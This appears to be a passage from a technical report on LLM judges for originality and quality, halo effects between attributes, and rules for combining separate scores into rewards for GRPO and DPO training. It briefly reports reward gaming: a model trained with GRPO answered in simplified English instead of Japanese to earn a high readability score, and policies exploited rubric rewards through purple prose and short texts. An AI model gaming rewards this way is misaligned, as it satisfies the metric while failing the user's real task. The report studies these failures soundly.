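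The examples made the models more accurate. Their correlations with the reference score rose from 0.60 and 0.67 to 0.74 and 0.76, while the human raters' correlation rose only from 0.44 to 0.47. But the examples also made the models' facet ratings nearly interchangeable with their originality ratings, with correlations as high as 0.99, which means the two ratings shared 98% of their variation. The human raters' four ratings correlated with one another at 0.45 to 0.67, so any two shared at most 45%.

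Human ratings contain more random error, which lowers their correlations, so the true difference is probably smaller than the measured one. The human ratings also show signs of a personal halo effect, since a rater's originality score correlated at least as strongly with the same rater's facet scores as with the expert reference (0.44 to 0.47).

Error alone can't explain the examples' effect on the models. Without examples, GPT-4o mini's cleverness scores were the least closely related to its originality scores, which is reasonable because cleverness is partly a matter of quality. With examples, that difference disappeared. This may be because the examples came with originality scores but no facet scores, so they showed the model what a 5 looks like but not how an idea could be uncommon without being clever. Laverghetta and colleagues used only one set of three examples per problem and did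 not vary their order, so other examples might have worked differently. A developer could try including a clever but familiar solution and a rare but clumsy one, with a score for each facet.

These results also show a risk in choosing a judge by accuracy alone. A developer who tested both prompts against human originality scores would pick the one with examples, but would then get three facet scores that add almost nothing to the first.

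### CorrGap, a test for dependence between attributes

A judge's originality and quality scores may correlate highly because original responses really are better, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that the judge confuses the two. Li and Chaturvedi designed a measure called CorrGap to address this problem. It requires texts that people have already rated on several attributes, and it tests whether a judge becomes less accurate when those ratings diverge.

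Suppose a developer wants to test a judge's scores for surprise in stories.

1. **Convert the human scores to percentiles.** Raters may give nearly every story a high score for one attribute and use the whole scale for another, so raw scores are hard to compare.
2. **Measure how far surprise departs from the rest.** For each story, the developer takes the difference between its percentile for surprise and its average percentile for the other attributes, ignoring the sign. A story at the 90th percentile for surprise and the 40th for everything else gets 50.
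3. **Split the stories.** Among stories with the same human score for surprise, the half with the larger differences goes into the high group and the other half into the low group. Both groups then contain the same mix of surprising and unsurprising stories.
4. **Compare the judge's accuracy.** The developer correlates the judge's surprise scores with the human ones in each group and calculates

CorrGap = | correlation in the low group − correlation in the high group |

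To see why this works, suppose a judge's score for surprise is really the average of surprise and general quality. For simplicity, the example uses raw scores instead of percentiles.

| Story | Human score for surprise | Human scores for everything else | Group | Judge's score for surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | Low | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | Low | 1 |
| C | 5 | 1 | High | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5 | High | 3 |

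The judge seems perfect in the low group because general quality happens to match surprise there, but in the high group it can't distinguish the most surprising story from the least surprising one. An ordinary accuracy test on a dataset made up mostly of stories like A and B would not reveal this failure.

Chance or human error, rather than the judge's bias, could also produce a gap. CorrGap ignores the sign, so it is almost never exactly zero. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, Li and Chaturvedi split the texts at random 1,000 times, keeping the same mix of human scores. Human error could produce a gap because a score that stands out from a text's other scores is more likely to be a mistake, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with it. However, people agreed with one another about equally well in both groups.

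The best check used a judge that should depend little on other attributes. FactScore breaks a summary into small claims and counts how many the source article supports, so elegant writing should hardly affect the result. With three language models, its CorrGap for factual consistency was 5.0 to 5.9 points (100 points equals a correlation of 1), and none of these gaps was statistically significant. When the same models analysed the summary and gave an ordinary consistency score, the gaps were 12.0 to 22.4 points, all significant. The matching in step 3 was necessary, because without it FactScore also had a significant gap with two of the three models.

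CorrGap still uses human scores as the standard, so it cannot detect a halo effect that all the raters share, and a judge with the same bias would look more accurate than it is.

### Results for stories

For stories, Li and Chaturvedi used Hanna, the source of the human ratings in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*. Hanna has no originality scale, and its closest attribute is surprise. Averaged over Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the CorrGap was 12.0 points for surprise, 17.9 for engagement and 15.1 for complexity. The gaps for relevance, coherence and empathy were only 5.2 to 5.6 points, about the same as FactScore's on summaries.

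A gap of 12 points is large for judges whose average correlation with people is only about 0.3. It means the surprise scores were least reliable for stories where a developer would most want a separate score, such as a surprising story with weak writing or a polished one with a predictable plot. CorrGap doesn't show which of the other attributes influenced the surprise score.

The larger gap for surprise does not show that other attributes influence these judges' surprise ratings twice as much as their coherence ratings. In the human ratings, surprise was only weakly related to relevance. If surprise often differs from the other attributes, its high group will contain more extreme cases, so the same bias in a judge will produce a larger gap.

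Larger models generally agreed more closely with people, but their gaps were not consistently smaller. Across the four writing tasks in the study, every model had a significant gap for at least some attributes.

### Deleting off-target reasoning

When a judge writes an analysis before its score, some of the analysis may concern the wrong attribute. In one of Li and Chaturvedi's examples, Qwen3 32B was scoring a story for relevance to its prompt, but its analysis included a remark that the story lacked a clear narrative structure. Their method, DimCheck, removes such remarks. A model reads the analysis alongside the definitions of the target attribute and one other attribute, and deletes anything that bears only on the other one. It repeats this for each remaining attribute. If the analysis has changed, the judge scores the text again using the edited analysis. In the example, the relevance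 score rose from 2 to 3, which matched the human score.

The next table compares DimCheck with simpler approaches on stories. The figures are average CorrGaps for all six attributes, so lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute per call | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| One attribute per call, with an instruction to ignore the others | 12.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
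| All six attributes in one call | 13.7 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| One attribute per call, then DimCheck | 11.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 |

DimCheck helped all three models slightly. For two of them, telling the judge to ignore the other attributes worked better. But with Qwen3, that instruction also reduced agreement with people on summaries of product and service reviews from 0.38 to 0.26, so it is not a safe substitute. Across all four tasks, DimCheck lowered the average gap by about 2 points and left overall agreement with people almost unchanged.

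DimCheck probably had only a small effect on stories because off-target remarks were common but seldom decided the score. It edited between 61% and 90% of the analyses, but only 3% to 7% of the scores changed. The judge also had access to the full story when it scored again, so whatever had influenced the first score could influence the second. Editing took about 120 minutes for a set of summaries that took 20 minutes to score, although Li and Chaturvedi cut the editing time to about 20 minutes by training a smaller model to do it.

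If an analysis of the Moon story's originality mentions the story's one wrong number, DimCheck should delete that remark. It could not help if the error lowered the score without being mentioned.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges compared people and language models on residual halo, the correlation between attribute scores that remains after removing the effects of real differences between the essays and of the raters' severity. The essays were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and each judge scored five writing skills in a single call. Mean residual halo was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

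Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges therefore seemed to show at least as much halo as people, and on average they narrowly exceeded the threshold that Sunkavalli had set before collecting the data. But the judges and the raters had scored different essays, in different languages, on different skills.

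Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays as the human raters and fitted one statistical model to both sets of scores, which reversed the result.

| Essays | People, calibrated alone | People, calibrated with the judges | Judges, calibrated with the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 |
| Second set | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 |

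No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The human raters' residual halo rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 when the judges' scores were added to the calculation, even though the human scores had not changed.

Part of this change probably comes from the arithmetic. The statistical model estimates each essay's quality from everyone's scores, then subtracts that estimate from each score. With two raters, each contributes half of the estimate, so subtracting it also removes much of each rater's general impression. A simplified calculation assumes four skills, equal variance for the general impression and the noise in each score, and no real differences between skills in the essays. It gives a residual halo of about 0.27 for two raters and 0.47 for thirteen, even if every rater behaves identically in both cases.

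The joint calibration also has a weakness, because eleven of its thirteen raters were machines. If people valued something in an essay that the machines missed, the people's scores for every skill would be higher than expected, which would look like halo. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and notes that an outside review prompted the second analysis after the first result was known. The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that machines show more halo than people, or establish that they show less.

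Its finding about separate calls is firmer, because it compares each judge with itself. When six inexpensive judges scored each skill in its own call, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The results for stories were mixed, with scoring everything in one call making CorrGap worse for two models and better for the third, but residual halo and CorrGap detect different problems. A judge's impression can vary between calls, so separate calls stop a single impression from affecting every score. They don't remove a lasting bias, such as a tendency to find polished stories more surprising, which CorrGap can detect even when all the judges share it. Separate calls are still worth paying for, but lower correlations between the scores don't prove that each score has become more accurate.

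### When machine labels are less correlated

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of tutoring, found the opposite pattern from Laverghetta and colleagues. People and a language-model judge labeled feedback that other models had written on computer science assignments. The 16 attributes included specificity, motivational tone and factual errors, but not originality. Several of the human labels for feedback quality were positively correlated, while most pairs of machine labels had correlations near zero. Qian and colleagues attribute the human pattern to the halo effect and see the judge's separate labels as an advantage.

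The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people labelled 200 pieces of feedback and the judge labelled a different set of 2,000. The judge also gave very high marks for content, so there is little variation to correlate. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 99.4 out of 100 across six content attributes, each scored from 0 to 2.

Low correlations can also come from labels that measure very little. Before choosing their final judge, Qian and colleagues tested four OpenAI models using ordinary prompts, with and without labelled examples. On content quality, the models' agreement with people was between −0.02 and 0.08 after correcting for chance, compared with an average of about 0.49 for the human coders. Training GPT-4.1 on 100 human-labelled cases raised the figure to 0.32, and this version labelled the 2,000 pieces of feedback. Agreement fell to zero when they added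 written explanations to the training labels, though that version was trained on only 45 cases.

Correlations of 0.99 in one study and near zero in another can't be combined into a general conclusion about machine halo, because the models, tasks and scales differed and neither number shows how much the attributes really overlapped. For training data, it is more useful to know whether a judge can rank responses by originality when the more original response is the worse one. A developer could have people rate both attributes for a few hundred responses, including plenty of dull but correct answers and original but flawed ones, and then measure the judge's accuracy on those two groups separately. The Japanese jokes that Sakabe and colleagues borrowed from other topics are an existing example of such cases, since people found them fairly novel but irrelevant. A judge suitable for scoring originality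 and quality separately should give these jokes ordinary marks for novelty and very low ones for relevance.

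## Turning separate scores into one reward

Even with a judge like that, a developer has two scores for each response, while GRPO needs one and DPO needs at least a ranking. SteerLM is an exception because it can use the separate scores directly. When one response is both more original and better than another, any sensible rule for combining the scores ranks it higher. The choice of rule matters when the more original response is the worse one.

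### Three stories and three rules

Suppose a policy writes three stories for the same prompt, and raters score each from 1 to 5 on novelty and on quality. The first story is startling but barely readable, the second is decent on both, and the third is polished but familiar.

| Story | Novelty | Quality | Sum | Product | Quality floor of 3, then novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startling | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Excluded |
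| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Wins |
| Familiar | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Allowed, but less novel |

The summed scores are equal, so under GRPO every story would match the group average and the policy would learn nothing from them. Multiplying the scores favours the balanced story. Using the floor also favours it, because any story below 3 for quality is removed and the most novel of the rest is chosen.

Changing the weights in the sum would not make the balanced story win. If novelty has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the startling story scores 1 + 4w, the balanced one scores 3 and the familiar one scores 5 − 4w. The startling story wins when w is above one half, the familiar one wins when w is below one half, and all three tie when w is exactly one half. If the balanced story had 2.9 for both attributes, it would lose at every weight, although its product of 8.4 would still be well ahead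 of the other two. A developer who wants novelty and quality in the same story may therefore need something other than a weighted sum.

Even so, weighted sums are common. LaMDA ranked its replies by a weighted sum, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write long stories with a reward that adds and subtracts points. A language-model judge awards up to 100 points for six good properties, such as character depth, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults, including predictability and generic language. The points available for each item act as its weight. Under such a rule, vivid scenes can make up for a predictable plot. *POLARIS* limits this compensation by removing all positive reward from a severely malformed story, however many points it earned.

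### Hidden weights in a product

Simonton multiplied novelty and usefulness so that neither could replace the other, and some recent training methods do the same. In *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a short piece of creative guidance for another model, and earns a reward that depends on the responses the guidance leads to. Part of that reward scores each response by

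deviation × sigmoid((q − T) / τ)

Deviation is the response's average distance in meaning from a set of reference responses to the same prompt, q is a reward model's quality score, T is a threshold, and τ sets how sharply the second factor rises around the threshold. With T = 3 and τ = 0.5, the second factor is 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98 for quality ratings of 1, 3 and 5. If novelty, on a scale from 0 to 1, replaces deviation, the startling story scores 0.02, the balanced one 0.25 and the familiar one 0.

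The sigmoid also keeps every quality score above zero, which matters for products because a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no natural zero. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a reward model's score directly by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. If two responses both score 2 for quality and have diversity values of 0.2 and 0.8, their products are 0.4 and 1.6, so the more unusual response gets the higher reward. If the reward model had scored every response 3 points lower, the products would be −0.2 and −0.8, and the more unusual response would get the lower reward.

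Li and colleagues chose to multiply the scores partly to avoid setting weights, but a product still weights its factors implicitly, because a factor that hardly varies has little influence on the ranking. Albalak and colleagues put every factor on a scale from 0 to 1 to equalise their impact, but some factors may still vary much more than others within that range. For example, if deviation stays between 0.3 and 0.4 while quality runs from 0.05 to 0.95, deviation can raise the product by at most a third, while quality can multiply it by up to 19.

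The difference between adding and multiplying may be small once the scores are on comparable scales. Li and colleagues trained one model on the product and another on the sum of the two scores after standardising them. The product did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a general test of answers (a 55% win rate versus 53%), and produced slightly more distinct responses per prompt (5.5 versus 5.2). On creative-writing prompts from another test, the sum was ahead by less than half a point. The results may be close because few of the sampled responses were as lopsided as the startling story, and the two rules would often agree on the rest.

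Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, accept Simonton's reason for multiplying but object that the plain product gives both criteria the same importance and pushes scores down. An idea rated 0.5 for both originality and utility gets 0.25. They propose a weighted geometric mean,

C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1

where U is utility and O is originality, both from 0 to 1. With equal exponents, the idea now gets 0.5, and an idea with no utility or no originality still gets 0.

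The correction matters more to people who read the scores than to a model that trains on them. With equal exponents, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks responses in the same order and DPO would use the same pairs. Unequal exponents can change the order. With ratings from 1 to 5 and exponents of 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for novelty, the familiar story scores 3.09 and the balanced one scores 3. As with the plain product, the result depends on where the scale starts. If the same ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the familiar story scores 0.

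### Setting a floor for quality

A quality floor is easier to explain than an exponent because the developer sets a minimum quality score and then favors the most original responses that meet it. A floor suits tasks with a clear minimum standard, such as a recipe that must be safe to eat.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a reward threshold to build pairs for DPO. The chosen response is the most diverse one above the threshold, and the rejected response is the least diverse one below it. The user sets the threshold and decides how to measure diversity.

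With only a few responses per prompt, this method can work against originality. If novelty measures diversity and the quality threshold is 3, the balanced story becomes the chosen response and the startling story, the only one below the threshold, becomes the rejected one. The policy then learns from a pair in which the rejected story is more novel. A larger sample would probably include a story that is both poor and dull, which would make a better rejected response. But the familiar story could never be rejected, because it scores 5 for quality, so this method doesn't directly discourage polished clichés.

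A floor also depends heavily on accurate quality scores near it. Suppose a policy produces 16 very strange stories with a true quality of 2, the floor is 3, and rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each story has only about a 2% chance of being rated above the floor, but the chance that at least one is rated above it is about 31%, and that story will probably win on novelty. Choosing the most novel response therefore tends to select responses whose quality was overrated. More raters per response would help, as would a higher floor or a gradual one like the sigmoid.

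### Effective weight

In a weighted sum, the weight that a developer writes down can be very different from the effective weight, which is how much the attribute actually moves the combined score. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure this influence by the correlation between each reward and the total. When the weights are equal, the correlation for novelty is

(variance of novelty + covariance of novelty and quality) / (SD of novelty × SD of the total)

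where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose a judge gives nearly every response a similar novelty score, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but spreads its quality scores widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the two are uncorrelated, the total correlates at 0.24 with novelty and 0.97 with quality. The developer gave them equal weights, yet the ranking follows quality almost completely.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a severe version of this when they trained a model to translate English into easy Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability scores varied more. In one example, a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO answered with a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese. The sentence scored 0.99 for readability, presumably because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

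Standardising both scores, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, removes the difference in spread. With equal weights, each score then correlates with the total at

√((1 + r) / 2)

where r is the correlation between the two. The next table applies this to three correlations from earlier sections: 0.94 for correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, 0.34 for creativity and quality in Open Assistant, and −0.3 for the imagined trade-off in the discussion of halo. The last two columns assume that the scores are normally distributed.

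| Correlation between novelty and quality | Correlation of quality alone with the sum | Pairs in which the more novel response is worse | Pairs in which adding novelty changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.34 | 0.82 | 39% | 19% |
| −0.3 | 0.59 | 60% | 30% |

When quality and novelty scores have a correlation of 0.94, the choice of weights hardly matters. A developer could leave novelty out and still get the same winner in 94% of pairs. Changing from equal weights to 90% quality and 10% novelty would leave the old and new totals correlated at 0.99. If the correlation between quality and novelty were −0.3, the same change would leave the totals correlated at only 0.68, so the weights would largely determine what the policy learns.

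A strong halo effect can therefore make a developer's choice of weights almost irrelevant, whatever the true relation between novelty and quality. Adding the ratings also increases the halo's share of the variance. In the earlier model of a rater with a general impression, the impression accounted for 40% of the variance in each rating. It enters the sum twice, so it accounts for about 63% of the sum's variance, while true originality and true quality together account for only 22%. The combined score is then close to an overall label, even though the developer collected two separate ratings.

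As with the Open Assistant ratings, a correlation across the whole dataset could be misleading here, so these calculations should use responses to the same prompt.

### Normalising each reward before adding

GRPO normally adds the rewards first and standardises the total within each group of responses. Ichihara and colleagues reverse the order, so that every reward has the same spread before the addition. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, take the same first step, with a weight for each reward if the developer wants one:

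A = w₁ × standardised novelty + w₂ × standardised quality

They then standardise A across the whole training batch, which keeps its size stable as developers add more rewards. The paper's experiments cover tool use, mathematics and code. Novelty and quality are this report's examples, used in place of the paper's rewards.

An example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards shows the difference. Suppose the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one. Ordinary GRPO standardises their totals, 0 and 1, to −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standardised values are the same. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and +1.41 in this second case, so a response that is both original and good is reinforced more strongly than one that is only original or only good.

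Separate normalisation does not break the three-way tie among the stories, because each story's standardised novelty and quality scores are opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method can separate responses with equal totals. In their example, the first two of three responses earn one reward and the third earns the other. But those standardised scores also cancel if the weights are equal. When two rewards add up to the same total for every response in a group, the developer must use unequal weights or a rule other than addition to separate the responses.

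Liu and colleagues' method mostly outperformed ordinary GRPO on the tasks they tested. With their method, a small Qwen model chose and used software tools correctly 32.8% of the time, versus 30.2% with GRPO, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time, versus 76.3%. But these rewards were easy to check, and originality scores are much noisier.

Standardising makes noise a particular problem because it gives a reward full influence even when the responses barely differ. Suppose eight answers to a factual question have almost the same originality, with a true standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 96% of the variance in the originality scores is then error. Standardising originality and quality separately still gives these scores as much influence as the quality scores.

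The evidence on dividing by the standard deviation fits this concern. Li and colleagues, whose reward model gave noisy scores, removed this step from GRPO, and the number of distinct responses per prompt rose from 3.4 to 5.5. Liu and colleagues made the same change with checkable tool-use rewards, and their model never learned the required format. For originality, a compromise would be to divide by a standard deviation estimated from the whole dataset, so that nearly identical answers keep nearly identical scores.

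Even correctly scaled weights may not produce the priorities a developer intended if one reward is much easier to earn than another. In the mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. Cutting the weight on length to three quarters or one half barely changed how often the model broke the limit on a hard set of competition problems. The model had learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, which somewhat reduced its accuracy.

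Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight then had more predictable effects.

A high originality score may often be easier to earn than a high quality score, since almost any model can write something strange. A developer could therefore count originality only when the quality score reaches a minimum. With a minimum of 3, the startling story totals 1 and the balanced and familiar stories total 6 each. The startling story can no longer win, and which of the other two scores higher depends on the weights.

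### Weights that depend on the prompt

The weights can change with the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the HelpSteer team, introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that works this way. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when someone wants help with algebra.

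ArmoRM works in two stages. First, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters learns to predict 19 separate ratings of a response, taken from several datasets that include HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Then a small network called a gating layer reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum

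R = g₁(x) × r₁ + g₂(x) × r₂ + … + g₁₉(x) × r₁₉

where x is the prompt, each r is a predicted rating and each g(x) is its weight for that prompt. The gating layer sees only the prompt, so it can't excuse a poor response by changing the standard after reading it.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. Wang, Xiong and colleagues had started from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, which scored 83.6. The comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings.

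None of the 19 ratings measures creativity or novelty, so the gating layer can't give either a weight, even for a poem. It can only favour existing ratings that happen to be higher for original poems. Adding a novelty rating would be simple in principle. The layer could then learn to weight it heavily for fiction and lightly for contracts, if the choices it learns from show that pattern.

Weights can also depend on the other answers in a group. *RLMR* (2025) combines a score for the quality of creative writing with a check on constraints such as word limits, and adjusts the weight on the constraints so that a response that breaks one always scores below its group's average. No fixed penalty can guarantee this. If four stories score 9, 6, 5 and 4 and the best one is too long, it needs a penalty of more than 4 points to fall below the average. If the scores are 7, 6, 6 and 5, a penalty of 1.4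 is enough. A developer could treat a minimum standard of accuracy in the same way, but an original story with one wrong number would then always score below average.

### Learning the weights from overall choices

ArmoRM's gating layer learns how much weight to give each score by training on pairs of responses labeled with an overall preference. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust the weights so that they predict which response was preferred. The developer doesn't have to guess the weights, but they depend on the overall label that the separate scores were meant to improve on.

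A developer could collect perfect originality scores from other people and still end up with a reward that almost ignores originality. This would happen if the developer fitted the weights to the pooled labels of the three imaginary raters in the Moon story. Those labels put the corrected original answer only 0.23 ahead, despite its 3-point lead on originality, so the fitted weights would be about 1.23 per point of correctness and 0.08 per point of originality, a ratio of 16 to 1.

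Typicality bias would lower originality's weight further, and the weights that best predict the raters' choices may include a negative one for originality. ArmoRM's gating layer doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't penalise originality directly and the lowest weight it can give is zero. Other ratings in the sum could still favour familiar text.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues had this problem with length. Most of their 19 ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so any set of non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from every other rating, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Learning the weights did not remove the bias, so the researchers had to know about it, have a rating for it and decide it was unwanted.

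A developer could correct for typicality bias in the same way, using Zhang and colleagues' measure of typicality. But the correction can also remove real differences in quality. Some long answers are better because they contain more, and some answers are improbable because they are muddled, so a rating that doesn't correlate with typicality isn't necessarily fair.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) includes creativity among ten scores used to predict an overall rating. Each score came from a different language-model judge, which rated answers from UltraFeedback on one attribute, such as truthfulness or clarity. To combine the scores, Sprejer and colleagues trained a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each judge and adds the results, and, separately, a small neural network.

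The additive model explained 57.5% of the variation in the overall ratings and the neural network 57.8%, compared with 49.8% for a plain average of the judges. Fitting a straight line to the average, which changes its scale but keeps the judges' weights equal, raised the figure to 54.4%, so learned weights and curves added only about 3 percentage points. A neural network can learn rules that a sum of curves can't, such as counting creativity only when an answer is truthful. It explained only 0.3 percentage points more than the additive model, so the overall ratings probably followed few such rules that could be detected from the ten scores.

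Sprejer and colleagues place creativity just behind the five most important judges, alongside helpfulness. They calculated importance as 1 minus the p-value, which measures how confident one can be that a judge contributes something, not how much it contributes. With enough data, a tiny contribution can score close to 1. A better test would be to remove the creativity judge, retrain the system and measure how much accuracy it loses.

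The creativity score didn't measure only originality either. Its instructions mention engaging presentation and reserve the top mark for answers that also have practical value, so some of the score's importance may come from quality. The overall ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a chief executive and a novelist. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because language models supplied both the scores and the ratings that the scores were supposed to explain.

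Learned weights are still useful because they describe what raters reward. If the weight on originality is close to zero for short stories, a developer can see that, ask whether it reflects considered taste or a bias, and change it. An ordinary reward model doesn't allow this. The circularity becomes harmful when the developer treats the learned weights as correct because they predict the labels well.

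### Who sets the weights

The alternative is to choose the weights openly, as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Too Late to Prune*, which reports a product design experiment with 148 teams in China. Some teams had a language model while looking for ideas, others had it only while selecting and developing them, and others never had it. Four experts rated the proposals, and the creativity score weighted originality at 0.70, appropriateness at 0.15 and elaboration (how fully a team had developed its idea) at 0.15.

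Kim and Runco suggest nearly the reverse for an East Asian setting, with 70% for utility and 30% for originality, arguing that traditional Chinese culture values usefulness more. Their numbers are an illustration, not estimates from data. Neither set of weights is a mistake, since Huang and colleagues wanted to measure creativity, while someone choosing a product to manufacture might reasonably care more about whether it works.

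Such a disagreement would matter more in some comparisons than in others. Teams with early access to the model beat those with late access by 0.36 points on originality, 0.34 on appropriateness and 0.37 on elaboration, so any positive weights would give an overall lead of about the same size. But teams with late access beat those with no model by 0.33 points on elaboration and only about 0.07 on originality, so their overall lead depends more on the weights. It was 0.13 points with the weights Huang and colleagues chose, and would have been about 0.20 with equal ones.

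What a reward includes can matter more than its weights. Huang and colleagues also tried a rule that weighted the three attributes equally and gave credit for the number of proposals, and the advantage of late access over no access rose from 0.21 to 1.02 standard deviations. Equal weights alone would have changed the result much less, so most of the increase must come from counting proposals. In preference data, a novelty scale that gives credit for every new idea in a response could similarly reward long lists.

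Developers often have to revise the reward after seeing what a policy trained on it produces. Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language because models trained toward the rubric's good properties had started to write purple prose. They also found that short stories could get inflated scores, since a short text has less room for mistakes, so they scaled the reward by length. Raising the weight on originality is likely to create similar loopholes.

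Before training, the developer can easily recalculate the winners under several weights, since the ratings already exist. Most pairs will probably keep the same winner. The developer can show the pairs whose winner changes to people who know the task, such as editors for fiction or doctors for medical advice, and ask which response they would want the model to learn from and why. Their answers are also overall choices, but they come from people the developer chose for that task and include reasons that the developer can check against the separate scores.

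## What models learn from separated scores

LaMDA's replies became more interesting after Google trained it on separate labels, but Google did not report repeating the training without the interestingness label. SteerLM could have shown what a creativity score adds, but its developers set creativity to 0 by default. Several later experiments come closer to isolating the effect of separate scores because they compare different ways of training the same model on creative tasks, but none of them changes only the form of the ratings.

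### The MuCE data

Ismayilzada and colleagues call their method Creative Preference Optimization (CrPO). To get preference pairs for it, they asked creativity researchers around the world for data and searched a public repository for more. The resulting dataset, MuCE, has more than 200,000 human responses, in 11 languages, to over 30 psychological tests of creativity. About 43% of the data had never been public, so language models are unlikely to have seen it in training. In one test, people make up nicknames for everyday objects. For a plate, "porcelain" got a low rating and "Shrunken UFO" a high one.

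Between 2 and 75 people rated each response for creativity. For each source dataset, a search algorithm picked the group of raters whose scores were most reliable. The researchers then combined those scores into one number from 10 to 50 for each response.

To make the pairs, they took two English responses to the same prompt and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used only responses on which all the raters agreed, dropped any that scored below 20, and settled on a minimum gap of 5 points between the two. This left 42,058 pairs from 142 prompts. About a quarter of the pairs come from a task about what would follow from an imaginary change, such as a society giving up money, and fewer than 4% come from stories.

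Requiring full agreement reduces noise, but Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide real differences of opinion, as the filters in the HelpSteer series can. The cut-off at 20 removes the least creative responses, which would have been the clearest examples of what to avoid.

Each pair records only which response people found more creative overall, a judgment that mixes originality with quality. CrPO gets its separate scores from software instead.

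### How CrPO changes the DPO loss

Ordinary DPO minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and the reference model is the policy after supervised fine-tuning. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. At the start of training both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1.

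CrPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

All four scores describe the preferred response and run from 0 to 1. The developer sets the λ values, which Ismayilzada and colleagues call injection weights. With λ_n = 1 and the others at 0, for example, only novelty counts.

The weight changes how much the policy learns from each pair, but it can't be negative, so it never reverses a preference. Each pair pushes the policy towards the response that people found more creative, or has no effect if the weight is zero. The rejected response's scores don't affect the weight, which depends only on novelty in the next table.

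| Pair | Novelty of preferred response | Novelty of rejected response | Weight | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Towards the more novel response |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Towards the less novel response |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Towards the more novel response |

At the start of training, pair B pushes the policy towards the less novel response six times as hard as pair C pushes it towards the more novel one. CrPO should still increase novelty overall, because pairs like A count most and people usually find novel ideas more creative. Weighting each pair based on the difference in novelty between its responses would match that goal more closely.

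The scores are rough. Diversity is a response's average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. Novelty is based on the average distance in meaning between the words of a response. It is the absolute difference between this average and the figure for the preferred responses as a group, so a response with unusually closely related words can count as novel.

Surprise is perplexity under Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Perplexities can differ enormously, so rescaling them to a range from 0 to 1 with the usual method would turn 10, 20, 40 and 1,000 into 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 1. A few very strange responses would then dominate the training, and when all four scores are in use, surprise would have little effective weight for nearly every other response. The quality score comes from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model trained on general preferences.

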